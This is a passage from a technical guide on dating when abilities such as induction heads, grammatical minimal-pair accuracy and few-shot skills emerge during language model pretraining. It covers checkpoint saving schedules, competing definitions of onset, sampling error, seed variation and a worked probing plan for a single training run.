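| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,820 | 2,870 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The observed date ranges from 25% earlier than the formula's to 58% later. That is good enough for planning, but the correlation of 0.986 that the paper reports between predicted and observed token counts makes the formula look more accurate than it is. Both counts include the factor B × C, so they would correlate even if the predicted number of updates were poor. In the paper's cross-validation, which is a fairer test, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation in the number of updates for models left out of the fit.

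Aoyama and colleagues tested the formula only up to about 2 million tokens per update and 7 billion parameters. Their only data at about 2 million tokens per update come from six Pythia models, which all have the same batch size and context length. The next largest updates had about 0.5 million tokens. The estimate of 250 updates for longer sequences is therefore an extrapolation from a single combination of settings.

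Runs with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens showed signs that a longer context might eventually delay the formation of induction heads, possibly because a head has to find its match among more tokens. Aoyama and colleagues say they don't know whether the delay is systematic.

### What the released checkpoints can date

The table applies the formula to several open models and gives the nearest public checkpoints on either side.

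| Model | Tokens per update | Estimated date | Nearest checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 2.1 million | step 390 | steps 256 and 512 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.2 million | step 250 | steps 150 and 600 |
| OLMo 2 1B, early re-run | 2.1 million | step 330 | steps 0 and 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 4.2 million | step 210 | steps 0 and 1,000 |

Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only family with early enough checkpoints, because OLMo's first one comes after about 4 billion tokens. OLMo 2 7B may be a second option. Hugging Face user Neelectric noticed that its checkpoints mostly come every 1,000 steps but include some irregular early ones, at steps 150, 600, 700, 850 and 900. The estimated onset falls between the first two.

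The early checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 are probably too far apart to show when induction heads form. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* provides these checkpoints from a re-run of the start of training, saved every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which tracks linguistic skills across them, reports that the series covers about 76 billion tokens, so neighboring checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. If the sequences are 4,096 tokens long, induction heads should form in the first third of the first gap.

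Olmo 3 has the same problem. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a sequence length of 8,192, four times the longest context used to fit the formula, so step 210 is a rough estimate of the onset. But the estimate would have to be too early by a factor of nearly five for the step-1,000 checkpoint to precede the onset. According to *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), the 32-billion-parameter version has been trained on about 8.4 billion tokens by step 1,000.

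Other families have even sparser checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* found that TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint comes after 10 billion tokens, while SmolLM3's are about 94 billion apart. Sparse checkpoints can still date a skill that develops over hundreds of billions of tokens. Liu and colleagues used about 20 checkpoints per model over up to a trillion tokens to order their 91 tasks. They describe the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, although 20 evenly spaced checkpoints over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. Either spacing would completely miss the formation of induction heads.

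### A saving schedule

For a new run, the formula can be used to decide where to concentrate the saves. A window from half the estimated date to four times that date covers all the errors in the comparison above. The later part leaves room for measures that lag behind attention, such as recall accuracy. Saving at intervals of one-tenth of the estimated date is frequent enough for most purposes, because changing only the seed shifted the onset by 2% to 16% (one standard deviation) in Aoyama and colleagues' runs.

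For a run with Pythia's settings, this means saving 36 checkpoints, one every 40 updates from step 200 to step 1,600. With batches of 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, it also means saving 36, one every 25 updates from step 125 to step 1,000. Pythia's schedule has only three checkpoints between steps 200 and 1,600.

Before the window, saves at step 0 and at powers of two provide the baseline. After it, there is no comparable formula for syntax or few-shot learning, so it makes sense to space the saves by ratio. If each save comes 25% later than the last, about 20 more will reach step 143,000. The schedule has about 65 checkpoints, fewer than half of Pythia's 154, and is enough to date the onset of a late skill to within 25%.

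Probing requires only the weights, so the optimizer state doesn't need to be saved. At two bytes per parameter, 36 copies of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 500 gigabytes. If that is too much, the random-token test can run every few updates during training without saving checkpoints, but then researchers can't try a different probe later.

If the run is already over, the remedy that takes the least compute is to repeat its beginning. The first 1,000 updates of a run with 4.2 million tokens per update use only 4.2 billion tokens. Ai2 warns that its re-run isn't identical to the original, even though it started from the same weights, because large training runs are not fully deterministic. An onset date from a re-run is therefore good evidence about the original, but it was measured on a different model.

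### Four definitions applied to one curve

After scoring the checkpoints, the researcher has to choose what counts as the onset. Suppose the best head's prefix-matching score is 0.02 at every checkpoint through step 300. It rises to 0.10 at step 400, 0.40 at step 500 and 0.60 at step 600, then gains 0.04 every 100 steps until the run ends at step 1,400 with a score of 0.92.

| Definition | Onset |
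|---|---|
| First knot of a three-piece linear fit | step 373 |
| Steepest slope (midpoint of the interval) | step 450 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.3 | step 500 |
| Half of the final score | step 600 |

The latest date is 60% later than the earliest, with no noise in the data and no disagreement about the scores.

The onset in Aoyama and colleagues' formula is the first knot. They fit three connected straight lines to the curve, for the flat start, the climb and the plateau, and take the point where the first two meet. Of the four definitions, this is the closest to the moment when a score leaves its baseline. But the knot can fall between checkpoints, which makes it look more precise than it is. In the example, the data show only that the climb began between steps 300 and 400. The method also assumes a curve with three phases, so it fits U-shaped syntax curves poorly.

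Dating an onset by the steepest slope requires no threshold, but it finds the point of fastest change, which comes after the skill starts to improve. The method is sensitive to noise, because one unusually low score followed by a normal one can produce the largest rise in the series. If checkpoints are unevenly spaced, the researcher must divide each rise by the number of training steps between the two checkpoints. Otherwise, the largest rise will tend to fall across the widest gap.

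A fixed threshold makes runs easy to compare, and it gave Liu and colleagues a more stable order of skills than a relative threshold did. But its value is arbitrary, and in the example a threshold of 0.1 puts the onset at step 400, while 0.5 puts it at step 600.

A threshold set at a fraction of the final score adapts to models with different ceilings, but the onset date can change if training continues. If the invented run had stopped at step 700 with a score of 0.64, half the final score would have been 0.32, and the onset would have moved from step 600 to step 500, even though the model at those steps would have been the same.

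Coarse checkpoints affect some definitions more than others. With Pythia's schedule, the same curve would have scores of 0.02 at step 256, 0.44 at step 512 and 0.76 at step 1,000. The fixed-threshold date moves only from step 500 to step 512, but the half-of-final date moves from step 600 to step 1,000. A useful report gives the definition, the last checkpoint before the onset and the first one after it. It is best to choose the definition before looking at the curves, because with four options a researcher could easily pick the one that gives the date they hoped for.

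### How many test items a date needs

Accuracy on a finite set of items is an estimate, with a standard error of:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true accuracy and n is the number of items. For one BLiMP paradigm of 1,000 pairs, the standard error at 80% accuracy is √(0.16 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. With 100 pairs it is 4 points. These figures assume that the pairs are independent, but BLiMP's pairs come from templates with a shared vocabulary, so the real uncertainty about the model's accuracy on the underlying rule is larger.

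Dividing the standard error of the accuracy by the slope of the accuracy curve gives the error in the onset date, measured in training steps. If accuracy is rising by 5 points every 1,000 steps as it crosses the threshold, the error is about 250 steps with 1,000 pairs and about 800 with 100. Dating a steep rise takes fewer items but more checkpoints than dating a slow one.

Noise also tends to make onsets look too early. Suppose true accuracy is 78% at five checkpoints in a row and the threshold is 80%. If each checkpoint gets a fresh sample of 100 pairs, the chance that at least one of the five scores reaches the threshold is about 90%. With 1,000 pairs, it is about 30%. Requiring two consecutive checkpoints above the threshold removes most of these false onsets. Using the same pairs throughout also helps, as it does for the loss-based score.

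### When accuracy makes a gradual change look sudden

The argument that sudden jumps can come from the scoring rule goes back to *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). That paper is about abilities that seem to appear abruptly as models get larger, but the same arithmetic applies during training. If per-token accuracy is p, all-or-nothing accuracy on an answer of L tokens is about p^L, while the expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls linearly as p rises.

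"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. Accuracy on long answers jumped with model size, but when the same answers were scored by the number of edits needed to correct them, performance improved steadily. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They had seemed unable to do arithmetic partly because the original test had too few questions to register a rare success. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

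Each minimal pair has a single right answer, so p^L does not apply, but accuracy still records only which sentence the model found more probable. Suppose the margins between acceptable and unacceptable sentences in a paradigm have a standard deviation of 1 nat, and their average rises by 1 nat per checkpoint, from −3 to 3. Accuracy at the seven checkpoints would be 0.1%, 2%, 16%, 50%, 84%, 98% and 99.9%. Most of the gain falls in the two middle intervals, although the average margin rises by the same amount in all six.

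For minimal pairs, the continuous score to plot beside accuracy is the margin rather than the log-probability of the acceptable sentence alone. If the acceptable sentence's log-probability rises from −40 to −34 nats while the unacceptable sentence's rises from −39 to −35, the acceptable sentence gains 6 nats but the margin rises by only 2, from −1 to 1. The other 4 nats come from general improvement on words the sentences share. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) makes a similar point about multiple-choice tests, where the result depends on the probability of the wrong options as well as the right one.

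For recall on repeated random tokens, the correct token's log-probability and rank are natural measures to report alongside accuracy. Aoyama and colleagues found that a model trained with 512 sequences per batch appeared to have failed the task when judged by accuracy, but its mean rank improved abruptly. The sudden change showed up in rank and not in accuracy, which is the reverse of what Schaeffer and colleagues describe, so continuous scores don't always make a curve smoother.

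Raw probability can also make steady improvement look sudden. If a token's log-probability rises steadily from −8 to −6, −4, −2 and 0 nats, its probability goes from 0.0003 to 0.002, 0.02, 0.14 and 1. On a plot with a linear axis, most of the rise appears in the last step. A jump in log-probability or rank is therefore better evidence of rapid learning than a jump in probability, though neither shows what happened between two checkpoints.

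### How much the date varies between runs

Most published onsets come from one training run per model. To let researchers check how typical such a run is, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, retrained five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. With the originals, there are ten runs per size, each with 154 checkpoints. The seed changes both the initial weights and the order of the data, so differences between runs could come from either or both.

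They found broadly consistent timing. Accuracy on BLiMP's gender-agreement pairs began to rise between steps 100 and 1,000. They also divided each run into phases using statistics of its weights, such as their overall size. In the 160-million-parameter model, the first phase change came at step 2,000 in every run. In the 14-million-parameter model, it came at step 5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 700 steps.

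The 410-million-parameter model was much less regular. Two of its ten runs had loss spikes and finished with unusually low accuracy. Even without those two, the first phase change came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600. These phases describe the weights rather than any particular skill, but the variation shows the risk of relying on a single run, which at this size would have had a one in five chance of being an outlier.

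The onset of a single skill can vary more between seeds than the onset of a broad phase. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used the same runs to date when models learned tasks such as completing a repeated string. They counted a task as learned when the correct token became the model's top prediction, and placed the onset midway between that checkpoint and the one before. Among models of the same size, the onset varied widely with the seed. Some of the smaller models never learned to complete the repeated string, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did.

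Larger models also learned earlier on average. Aoyama and colleagues found that size makes no difference, but the two studies date different events. A head can start to match prefixes at the same step in a small model and a large one, and the large one may still turn this into a correct top prediction sooner. Baherwani and colleagues also used a single prompt for each date. When they tried several copying prompts, the same model learned them at different times, although it used many of the same heads for each, so a date from one prompt partly depends on the choice of prompt.

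To save computation, they located each onset by binary search. They tested a checkpoint in the middle of the run, then one in the middle of whichever half contained the change, and kept halving until they found the onset. This takes about eight tests instead of 154, but it works only if the model never loses the skill after gaining it. They checked that this assumption held for their tasks, but it would not hold for a BLiMP paradigm whose accuracy rises, dips and recovers.

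The jumps they saw were in probability, which can exaggerate suddenness. Their intervention provides better evidence. They imposed the attention patterns of selected heads from the first successful checkpoint on the checkpoint before it, which recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier model could already do the rest of the task, so the change in attention accounts for most of the jump. But most of these checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so the attention could have changed gradually in between.

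Averaging over seeds can hide a sudden onset. If ten runs each go from 0% to 100% in a single jump, at steps 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000, their average rises steadily by 10 points every 1,000 steps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes a related effect across model sizes, where some seeds give a smooth trend and others an abrupt one. It is therefore better to date each run separately and report the median and range. Runs that never learn the skill should count as having an onset after the last checkpoint, because leaving them out would make a model that often fails to learn the skill appear to learn it quickly.

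### Circuit timing in three models

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) shows how much the choice of checkpoints can shape a comparison. Xu compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which activates about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The test sequences were random except for one repeated pair. A head counted as an induction head if it gave the correct token more than 50 times the attention it gave a typical other position. For each model, the table gives the first sampled checkpoint with at least three such heads and the sampled checkpoint before it.

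| Model | Previous checkpoint | At least three induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1.1 billion tokens | 6.3 billion tokens |
| OLMo 1B | 10 billion tokens | 23 billion tokens |
| OLMoE | none | 20 billion tokens |

OLMoE's first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already has induction heads, so they may have formed at any time before that. In Pythia, a separate measurement in the same paper shows a head with a selectivity of 125 at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. The first induction head had therefore appeared by then, and the date of 6 billion partly reflects which checkpoints Xu sampled. These dates do not establish that induction heads formed three or four times later in the OLMo models.

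The difference between Pythia and OLMo 1B is better supported, because the intervals don't overlap. But OLMo's finished circuit has only three heads above the cutoff, so OLMo reaches the milestone only when it has all three, whereas Pythia already had at least five at 6.3 billion tokens. The paper is also inconsistent about when OLMo's first head passed the cutoff. One table implies that it had done so by 2 billion tokens, OLMo's earliest checkpoint, but the text gives about 10 billion. If the table is right, the two models may have started forming their circuits at about the same time. The models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison can't show whether either one caused a gap.

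The date also changes greatly if a circuit is dated by its final members instead of its first. Xu compared the heads that first passed the cutoff with those in the final circuit, and found that only about a third of the two groups' combined members were in both. OLMoE had at least five induction heads by 20 billion tokens, but the last of the four heads in its final circuit did not pass the cutoff until 1,677 billion. The earlier figure is closer to the onset of the skill.

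Xu also tracked attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. In OLMo 1B, their share of all heads rose from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion, the next sampled checkpoint. Xu calls this a sharp transition, but the gap between those checkpoints is about half of Pythia's entire training run, and a steady rise across it would have produced the same two measurements.

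Numerical precision is a concern for any early checkpoint. Xu had to run the earliest Pythia 1B checkpoints at 32-bit precision because some attention values were too small for 16-bit numbers, which made the selectivity ratios undefined.

### Updates, tokens or compute

Which of two runs learned a skill earlier can depend on whether training is plotted in updates or tokens. In Aoyama and colleagues' runs with a context of 1,024 tokens, induction heads formed after about 3,200 updates with 16 sequences per batch and after about 810 updates with 512 sequences per batch. The large-batch run needed about a quarter as many updates but eight times as many tokens (426 million versus 53 million).

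The formula shows the same reversal in general. Doubling the batch size cuts updates by about 23% and raises tokens by about 55%. Doubling the context length cuts updates by about 35% and raises tokens by about 30%. Neither axis is the correct one, since the timing depends on both. The formula's exponents come only from induction heads, so we have no reason to expect them to align the onsets of other skills.

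Updates and tokens give the same order when runs share a batch size and context length, so either can be used. Otherwise, readers need both the batch size and the context length to convert between updates and tokens.

Plotting a skill against training compute shows how much computation a model used before learning it. Training compute is commonly estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, in arithmetic operations. If induction heads form after the same number of tokens in Pythia-70M and Pythia-6.9B, the larger model has used about 100 times as much compute by then. On a compute axis, it would therefore seem to learn the skill much later, even though both models were trained on the same text in the same number of updates.

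Dating an onset by compute is most useful when models share a schedule but use different amounts of compute per update. In Kapl and colleagues' comparison, the depth-grown model and the ordinary one made the same number of updates on the same tokens, but the grown model used an estimated 26% less compute because it had fewer layers for part of the run. Since it used less compute only while it was shallower, the difference in compute at the onset of an early skill would be much larger than 26%.

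Training curves often use a logarithmic step axis, which can also make a gradual increase look like a jump. On this axis, the stretch from step 100 to step 200 is as wide as the stretch from 50,000 to 100,000, so an increase spread evenly over the second half of a run takes up very little of the plot. Plotting the same scores on a linear axis is a quick way to check.

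## Combining probes for a pretraining run

A jump in one probe's score at step 1,000 shows that the model changed around then, but it may have learned several things at once. Running other probes on the same checkpoints narrows down what it learned, because each explanation predicts which scores should change and which should not.

### Five stages in one small model

Hoogland and colleagues ran several probes side by side on their two-layer model, which trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. They saved a checkpoint every ten steps but used only every tenth checkpoint for most of the analysis.

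The previous-token score measures each head's attention from the last token to the one before it, using 10,000 random sequences of 16 to 64 tokens. The prefix-matching score uses 10,000 random sequences of 128 tokens, each containing one repeated token. The in-context learning score uses 100,000 rows of held-out text. The bigram score compares the model's predictions with how often each token follows the current one in the training data. The phrase score covers 1,000 common phrases of each length. It divides the average loss at a given position in ordinary text by the loss on the last token of phrases of that length, so general improvement in the model largely cancels out.

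The paper describes the prefix-matching score as attention to the earlier copy of the current token, but an induction head should attend to the token after that copy. The mistake may be only in the description, because the heads whose scores rose also read the output of previous-token heads, as induction heads do. Anyone reusing the recipe should check which position the code measures.

Alongside the probes, they tracked the local learning coefficient, which measures how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly:

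λ = nβ × (average loss at nearby weights − loss at the checkpoint)

The factor nβ is a constant. λ is low when many small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and the model's current solution is simple in that sense. Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages at the points where the λ curve flattened.

| Steps | Tokens by the end of the stage | Scores that changed |
|---|---|---|
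| 0–900 | 0.09 billion | Bigram score |
| 900–6,500 | 0.67 billion | Phrase scores for three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | 0.87 billion | Previous-token score |
| 8,500–17,000 | 1.7 billion | Previous-token, prefix-matching and in-context learning scores |
| 17,000–50,000 | 5.1 billion | No significant change |

Together, the scores support the claim that the model built an induction circuit in order and then used it on real text. No single score is enough. Previous-token attention alone is poor evidence of induction because it had already risen slightly in some heads during the second stage, when the model was learning common phrases, which may also involve attending to the previous token. Prefix matching alone wouldn't show that the circuit helped on real text, and the in-context learning score alone wouldn't show which mechanism had formed.

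The stage boundaries come from the loss landscape, so they don't depend on any of the probes. This is an advantage over the phase change in Olsson and colleagues' paper, whose boundaries came from the in-context learning score itself. But Hoogland and colleagues found the stages first and then looked for scores that changed in each one, so the match between stages and scores is partly a result of selection. The boundaries also depend on checkpoint spacing and on how much the researcher smooths the curve. In five runs with different seeds, the first four stages appeared every time, while the last one split further in three.

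Measuring the coefficient doesn't require choosing a skill to test, so it can reveal changes that the chosen probes miss. It fell during the third stage, which means the model became simpler, and Hoogland and colleagues don't know why. A one-layer model showed a similar unexplained fall between steps 400 and 900.

This model also shows the risk of planning checkpoints from a formula. For its batch size and context length, the formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts induction heads at about 1,400 updates, but the prefix-matching scores rose only after step 8,500. A researcher who saved densely only around the predicted step would have missed the onset. The model had a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and no MLP layers, either of which might explain the gap.

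*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) paired the induction score with a measure of how strongly the model's losses on two groups of tokens are linked. On repeated random sequences, the link between the two copies strengthened as induction heads formed, while links involving unrepeated tokens did not change. Public Pythia checkpoints showed only a hint of this, so the researchers trained a small transformer and saved it far more often. The order of the two changes is still uncertain, because the induction score rises just before the link strengthens according to the text, but at the same time according to a figure caption.

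### Ninety-one tasks across ten models

Liu and colleagues used many more probes on much larger models to test their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that models acquire skills in a stable order, learning simple skills before the ones built from them. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", translating a word or naming a capital. Another 38 tasks are composites that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

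They tested about 20 checkpoints per model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training, in models from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The paper lists nine models: three sizes of OLMo-2, one Olmo 3, two models from the LLM360 project and three sizes of Pythia. Its correlation table also includes Pythia-2.8B, so it reports correlations for 45 pairs of models instead of the 36 that nine models would give. The extra model hardly changes the result, since the mean correlation is 0.81 with it and 0.82 without it.

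Copying came first in the shared order. Simple string operations, fact extraction and working out what a pronoun refers to came next, then logic and simple world knowledge, and finally multistep arithmetic. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

Those correlations partly reflect which tasks the models could learn at all. Tasks that a model never learned tie for last in its ranking, so failing the same tasks raises the correlation between two models' rankings even if they learned the other tasks in different orders.

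The agreement also depends on the definition of onset. In a follow-up on nine models, the mean correlation was 0.86 when the threshold was 50% accuracy, and 0.79 when the model had to stay above 80% for three checkpoints. It fell to 0.53 when the threshold was 50% of each model's best score, and to 0.50 when it was 80% of that score. Under both relative definitions, the correlation between Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-2 13B was below 0.1. This supports Liu and colleagues' explanation that relative thresholds mean different things in weak and strong models.

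Many tasks also have few items. Copying has 20, and each of three true-or-false logic tasks has 12. A model that guessed on all 12 items would have about a 2% chance of exceeding 80%, and about a one-in-three chance of doing so at least once over 20 independent checkpoints. Requiring scores above 80% at three checkpoints in a row makes such false onsets very unlikely.

### Whether composite skills come after their parts

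In 54 of 76 cases (71%), the composite task emerged no earlier than its component tasks. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in three it emerged before both. There are only 38 composite tasks, and it is unclear what the other 38 cases are.

A tie counts in favor of the hypothesis, and wide checkpoint spacing produces many ties. Suppose a composite and its two components each emerge at one of five checkpoints, chosen at random. The composite would emerge no earlier than either component 44% of the time, compared with 33% if ties were impossible. The observed 71% is well above both figures, but it is weaker evidence than it would be with closely spaced checkpoints.

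Some of the exceptions may come from how the tasks were built. All three cases in which the composite emerged before both of its parts involve finding a first letter. In the paper's examples, the simple task asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composites use a single word. Other composites have shortcuts. For example, the last letter of "Afghanistan" reversed is the first letter of the original word, so a model can answer "A" without reversing anything. A study of composite skills therefore needs to check that each composite requires its parts.

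Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curve of a composite task from the curves of tasks with similar function vectors. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. When they predicted from simple tasks alone, the average error in accuracy rose by 13.5 percentage points, so including other composite tasks accounted for much of the success. The method can't forecast a skill that a model doesn't yet have, because it computes function vectors from prompts that the model answers correctly. For an ongoing run, the vectors would have to come from another model.

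### What wide spacing and few-shot prompts hide

If checkpoints are saved every 20 billion tokens, copying that first appears at the 20-billion-token checkpoint may have emerged at 1 billion tokens or at 19 billion, and two skills learned 10 billion tokens apart can first appear at the same checkpoint. OLMo-2 1B could already copy a recurring label after 21 billion tokens, and *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* found that the mechanism was in place too, since disabling 16 heads that attend to repeated tokens reversed the model's preference for the repeated label. Both the behavior and the mechanism therefore formed at some unknown point before that checkpoint.

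Few-shot prompts create a different problem, because they can make a skill appear later than the model learned it. Liu and colleagues designed the tasks for in-context learning, so a correct answer usually requires the model to work out the task from examples as well as to know the answer. The measured onset is the point at which the model can do both. Suppose a model can complete "She was" with "running" where the context calls for it after 5 billion tokens, but can't follow worked examples until 40 billion. The few-shot test wouldn't detect its knowledge of word forms until 40 billion. If few-shot learning is the limiting factor on many tasks, an improvement in it could look like dozens of new skills emerging together.

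Other question formats can shift a date even further. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested when a model could retrieve facts in different formats. Sentence completion worked by step 70,000, open questions by step 85,000 and multiple choice by step 99,000, but multiple-choice questions with a negation didn't work until step 868,000. Of the facts that the model could already retrieve in another format, 72.3% had emerged in multiple choice by the expected step but only 31.9% in sentence completion, so learning each format once doesn't fully explain the delay.

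Testing the same knowledge in two formats helps separate that knowledge from the ability to handle a format. For word forms, one version could give five worked examples and the other an ordinary sentence with the final word missing. If the model improves on the sentence version first, the timing of its later improvement on the few-shot version reflects its ability to use examples.

### Using the tasks to compare training methods

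In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) reused an expanded, 130-task version of the suite to test whether training on symbolic data first helps a model learn language. They trained four versions of a 254-million-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Three had first trained on roughly 2.5 billion tokens of symbolic data, which were logical derivations, nested brackets or operations such as sorting. The fourth trained only on the web text.

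The usual measures barely distinguished the models. The average loss of the logic-trained model was only about 0.01 nats lower than that of the unprepared one. All four models reached about 80% on BLiMP within 10 to 25 billion tokens and then leveled off. On the 17 tasks that Cheng and colleagues selected from the suite, however, average accuracy was still rising, and the models remained apart:

| First stage of training | Final accuracy on 17 tasks |
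|---|---|
| Logical derivations | 87.4% |
| Nested brackets | 80.3% |
| None | 77.3% |
| Sorting and set operations | 76.8% |

The logic-trained model also reached an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the unprepared model. The broad set of tasks therefore remained informative after BLiMP had leveled off, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Each method has only one full training run. One of the 17 tasks has a single item, which moves the average by 5.9 points if all tasks count equally, and two others have six items each. Cheng and colleagues also kept only tasks on which at least one of the models with symbolic training reached 80%, which would exclude any task that only the unprepared model learned.

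The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.90, but each comparison covers only 10 to 15 tasks. The checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart, or about 1.6 billion tokens.

None of these results show why the logic-trained model learned faster. Logical derivations repeat symbols constantly, so the model may have begun natural-language training with attention heads that could almost perform induction. A random-token test on closely spaced checkpoints from the first few thousand steps would check this. If logic-trained models began copying sooner, their later lead might come partly from that and not from anything specific to logic.

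### A plan for one run

Suppose a team is training a 1-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, with Pythia's batch size and sequence length. If the team saves a checkpoint every 40 steps from step 200 to step 1,600, and at wider intervals before and after, it will have about 65 checkpoints. The team could run the following probes.

| Probe | Items | Control | When to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
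| Bigram score | 5,000 positions in held-out text | The best score that token-pair counts allow | Up to step 1,600 |
| Previous-token, prefix-matching and copying scores | 1,000 inputs, each with two copies of 20 to 80 random tokens | Different distances between the copies | Every checkpoint |
| Recall of random tokens | The same 1,000 inputs | The second copy placed after unrelated tokens | Every checkpoint |
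| In-context learning score | 10,000 held-out documents, cut to 512 tokens | The same score on tokens that copying can't predict | Every checkpoint |
| Minimal pairs | All 67 BLiMP paradigms, 1,000 pairs each | A 5-gram model and a split by exposure | Every checkpoint |
| Few-shot tasks | 10 tasks with 200 items each, never showing the answer in the examples | Shuffled answers, and ordinary sentences testing the same knowledge | Every checkpoint from step 1,000 |
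| Function-vector scores | 29 tasks with 100 prompts each | Randomly chosen heads in the same layers | About eight checkpoints |

The bigram score is mainly a contrast. It should improve before the model learns induction, and a probe whose score jumps at the same time probably reflects word frequencies or common word pairs.

With 200 items per few-shot task, the standard error at 50% accuracy is 3.5 points, compared with 11 points for 20 items. Scoring two halves of the items separately is a quick way to check the estimated onset of each skill. If the estimate is step 4,000 from one half and step 9,000 from the other, the items are too few or too varied to date the onset precisely.

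Apart from the function-vector scores, the probes process about 7 million tokens per checkpoint, mostly for the in-context learning score. Over 65 checkpoints that is about 455 million tokens. Processing a token takes roughly a third as much compute as training on it, so the total is about 0.05% of the training run's compute.

Function-vector scores take much more compute because the researcher has to test every head separately. The sizes in the table follow Kapl and colleagues, who used ten worked examples per prompt. At these sizes, a model with 128 heads requires over 370,000 prompts for a single checkpoint. It makes sense to run this test only at checkpoints where few-shot accuracy changes or a strong induction head starts to weaken.

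The team should fix the test items and the definition of onset before training starts. During training, it should run the random-token test and keep saving checkpoints every 40 steps until recall has leveled off, even if that is well after step 1,600. Induction can appear late, as it did in Hoogland and colleagues' model.

Repeating the first 1,600 steps with a different seed would take about 1% of the full run's compute and give a second estimate of when each early skill appears. A one-layer version trained for the same number of steps would take even less compute and serve as a control for mechanisms that need two layers.

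### Reading agreement and disagreement

The next table gives the most likely explanation for each combination of results and a test that could rule it out.

| What rises or falls | What stays flat | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram score and some minimal pairs improve | Prefix matching, recall | The model is learning word frequencies and common pairs | Score the same pairs with a 5-gram model |
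| Previous-token attention rises | Prefix matching | Half of the induction circuit is forming, or the model is learning phrases | Save more often and follow the same heads |
| Prefix matching, recall and the in-context learning benefit rise | Few-shot accuracy, benefit on uncopyable tokens | Copying has begun | Repeat with a second seed |
| Prefix matching rises | Recall | Heads find the match but don't promote it strongly enough | Compute signed copying scores and try common tokens |
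| Benefit on uncopyable tokens rises | Recall | The model uses context in another way | Plot the loss at every position |
| Accuracy on ordinary sentences rises | Few-shot accuracy | The model has the knowledge but can't yet use the examples | Add examples or simplify the prompt |
| Few-shot accuracy rises on many tasks at once | Accuracy on ordinary sentences | The model has become better at following examples | Compute function-vector scores |
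| In-context learning benefit falls | Recall, few-shot accuracy | Early predictions are improving faster than late ones | Compare early and late loss |
| Every score jumps between two checkpoints | None | The checkpoints may be too far apart | Rerun that interval and save more often |
| Every score drops | None | Training may have become unstable | Check for a loss spike and numerical errors |

An invented run shows how to use it, with the benefit in nats.

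| Step | Best prefix-matching score | Recall | Benefit | Benefit on uncopyable tokens | Few-shot accuracy | Ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.03 | 0% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1% | 20% |
| 800 | 0.82 | 55% | 0.40 | 0.11 | 2% | 35% |
| 8,000 | 0.95 | 93% | 0.41 | 0.15 | 18% | 70% |
| 80,000 | 0.90 | 96% | 0.37 | 0.17 | 46% | 85% |

Between steps 400 and 800, the model began to copy. Its in-context learning score more than tripled, but almost all of the increase was on tokens that copying can predict, and few-shot accuracy barely changed. A researcher who measured only the in-context learning score might have reported that the model had become able to learn from examples.

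Few-shot accuracy began to rise between steps 800 and 8,000, by which time the model could already complete many of the ordinary sentences. The timing of the rise therefore mainly reflects when the model began to use examples. After step 8,000 the overall benefit fell slightly, but recall and few-shot accuracy both rose, so the fall doesn't indicate a loss of ability. The best induction head also weakened a little, but since recall didn't fall, that head may be taking on another function.

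If two scores still jump together when measured at more closely spaced checkpoints, an intervention may help separate them. When Baherwani and colleagues transplanted attention patterns into the checkpoint before a skill appeared, performance recovered more as they included more heads, so testing only the best head could miss the effect. A researcher could transplant the patterns from one set of heads and measure both scores. If only one recovers, the two scores depend at least partly on different changes in the model. If both recover, they probably share a mechanism, though the set may include some heads that serve only one of the skills.

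### When a probe stops being informative

Several of these probes are most useful in the first few billion tokens. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, the bigram score was best at step 900, after less than 0.1 billion tokens, when it was only 0.3 nats from the best possible score. After that point, the bigram score can worsen as the model improves, because a model that learns to use more context may move away from bigram predictions.

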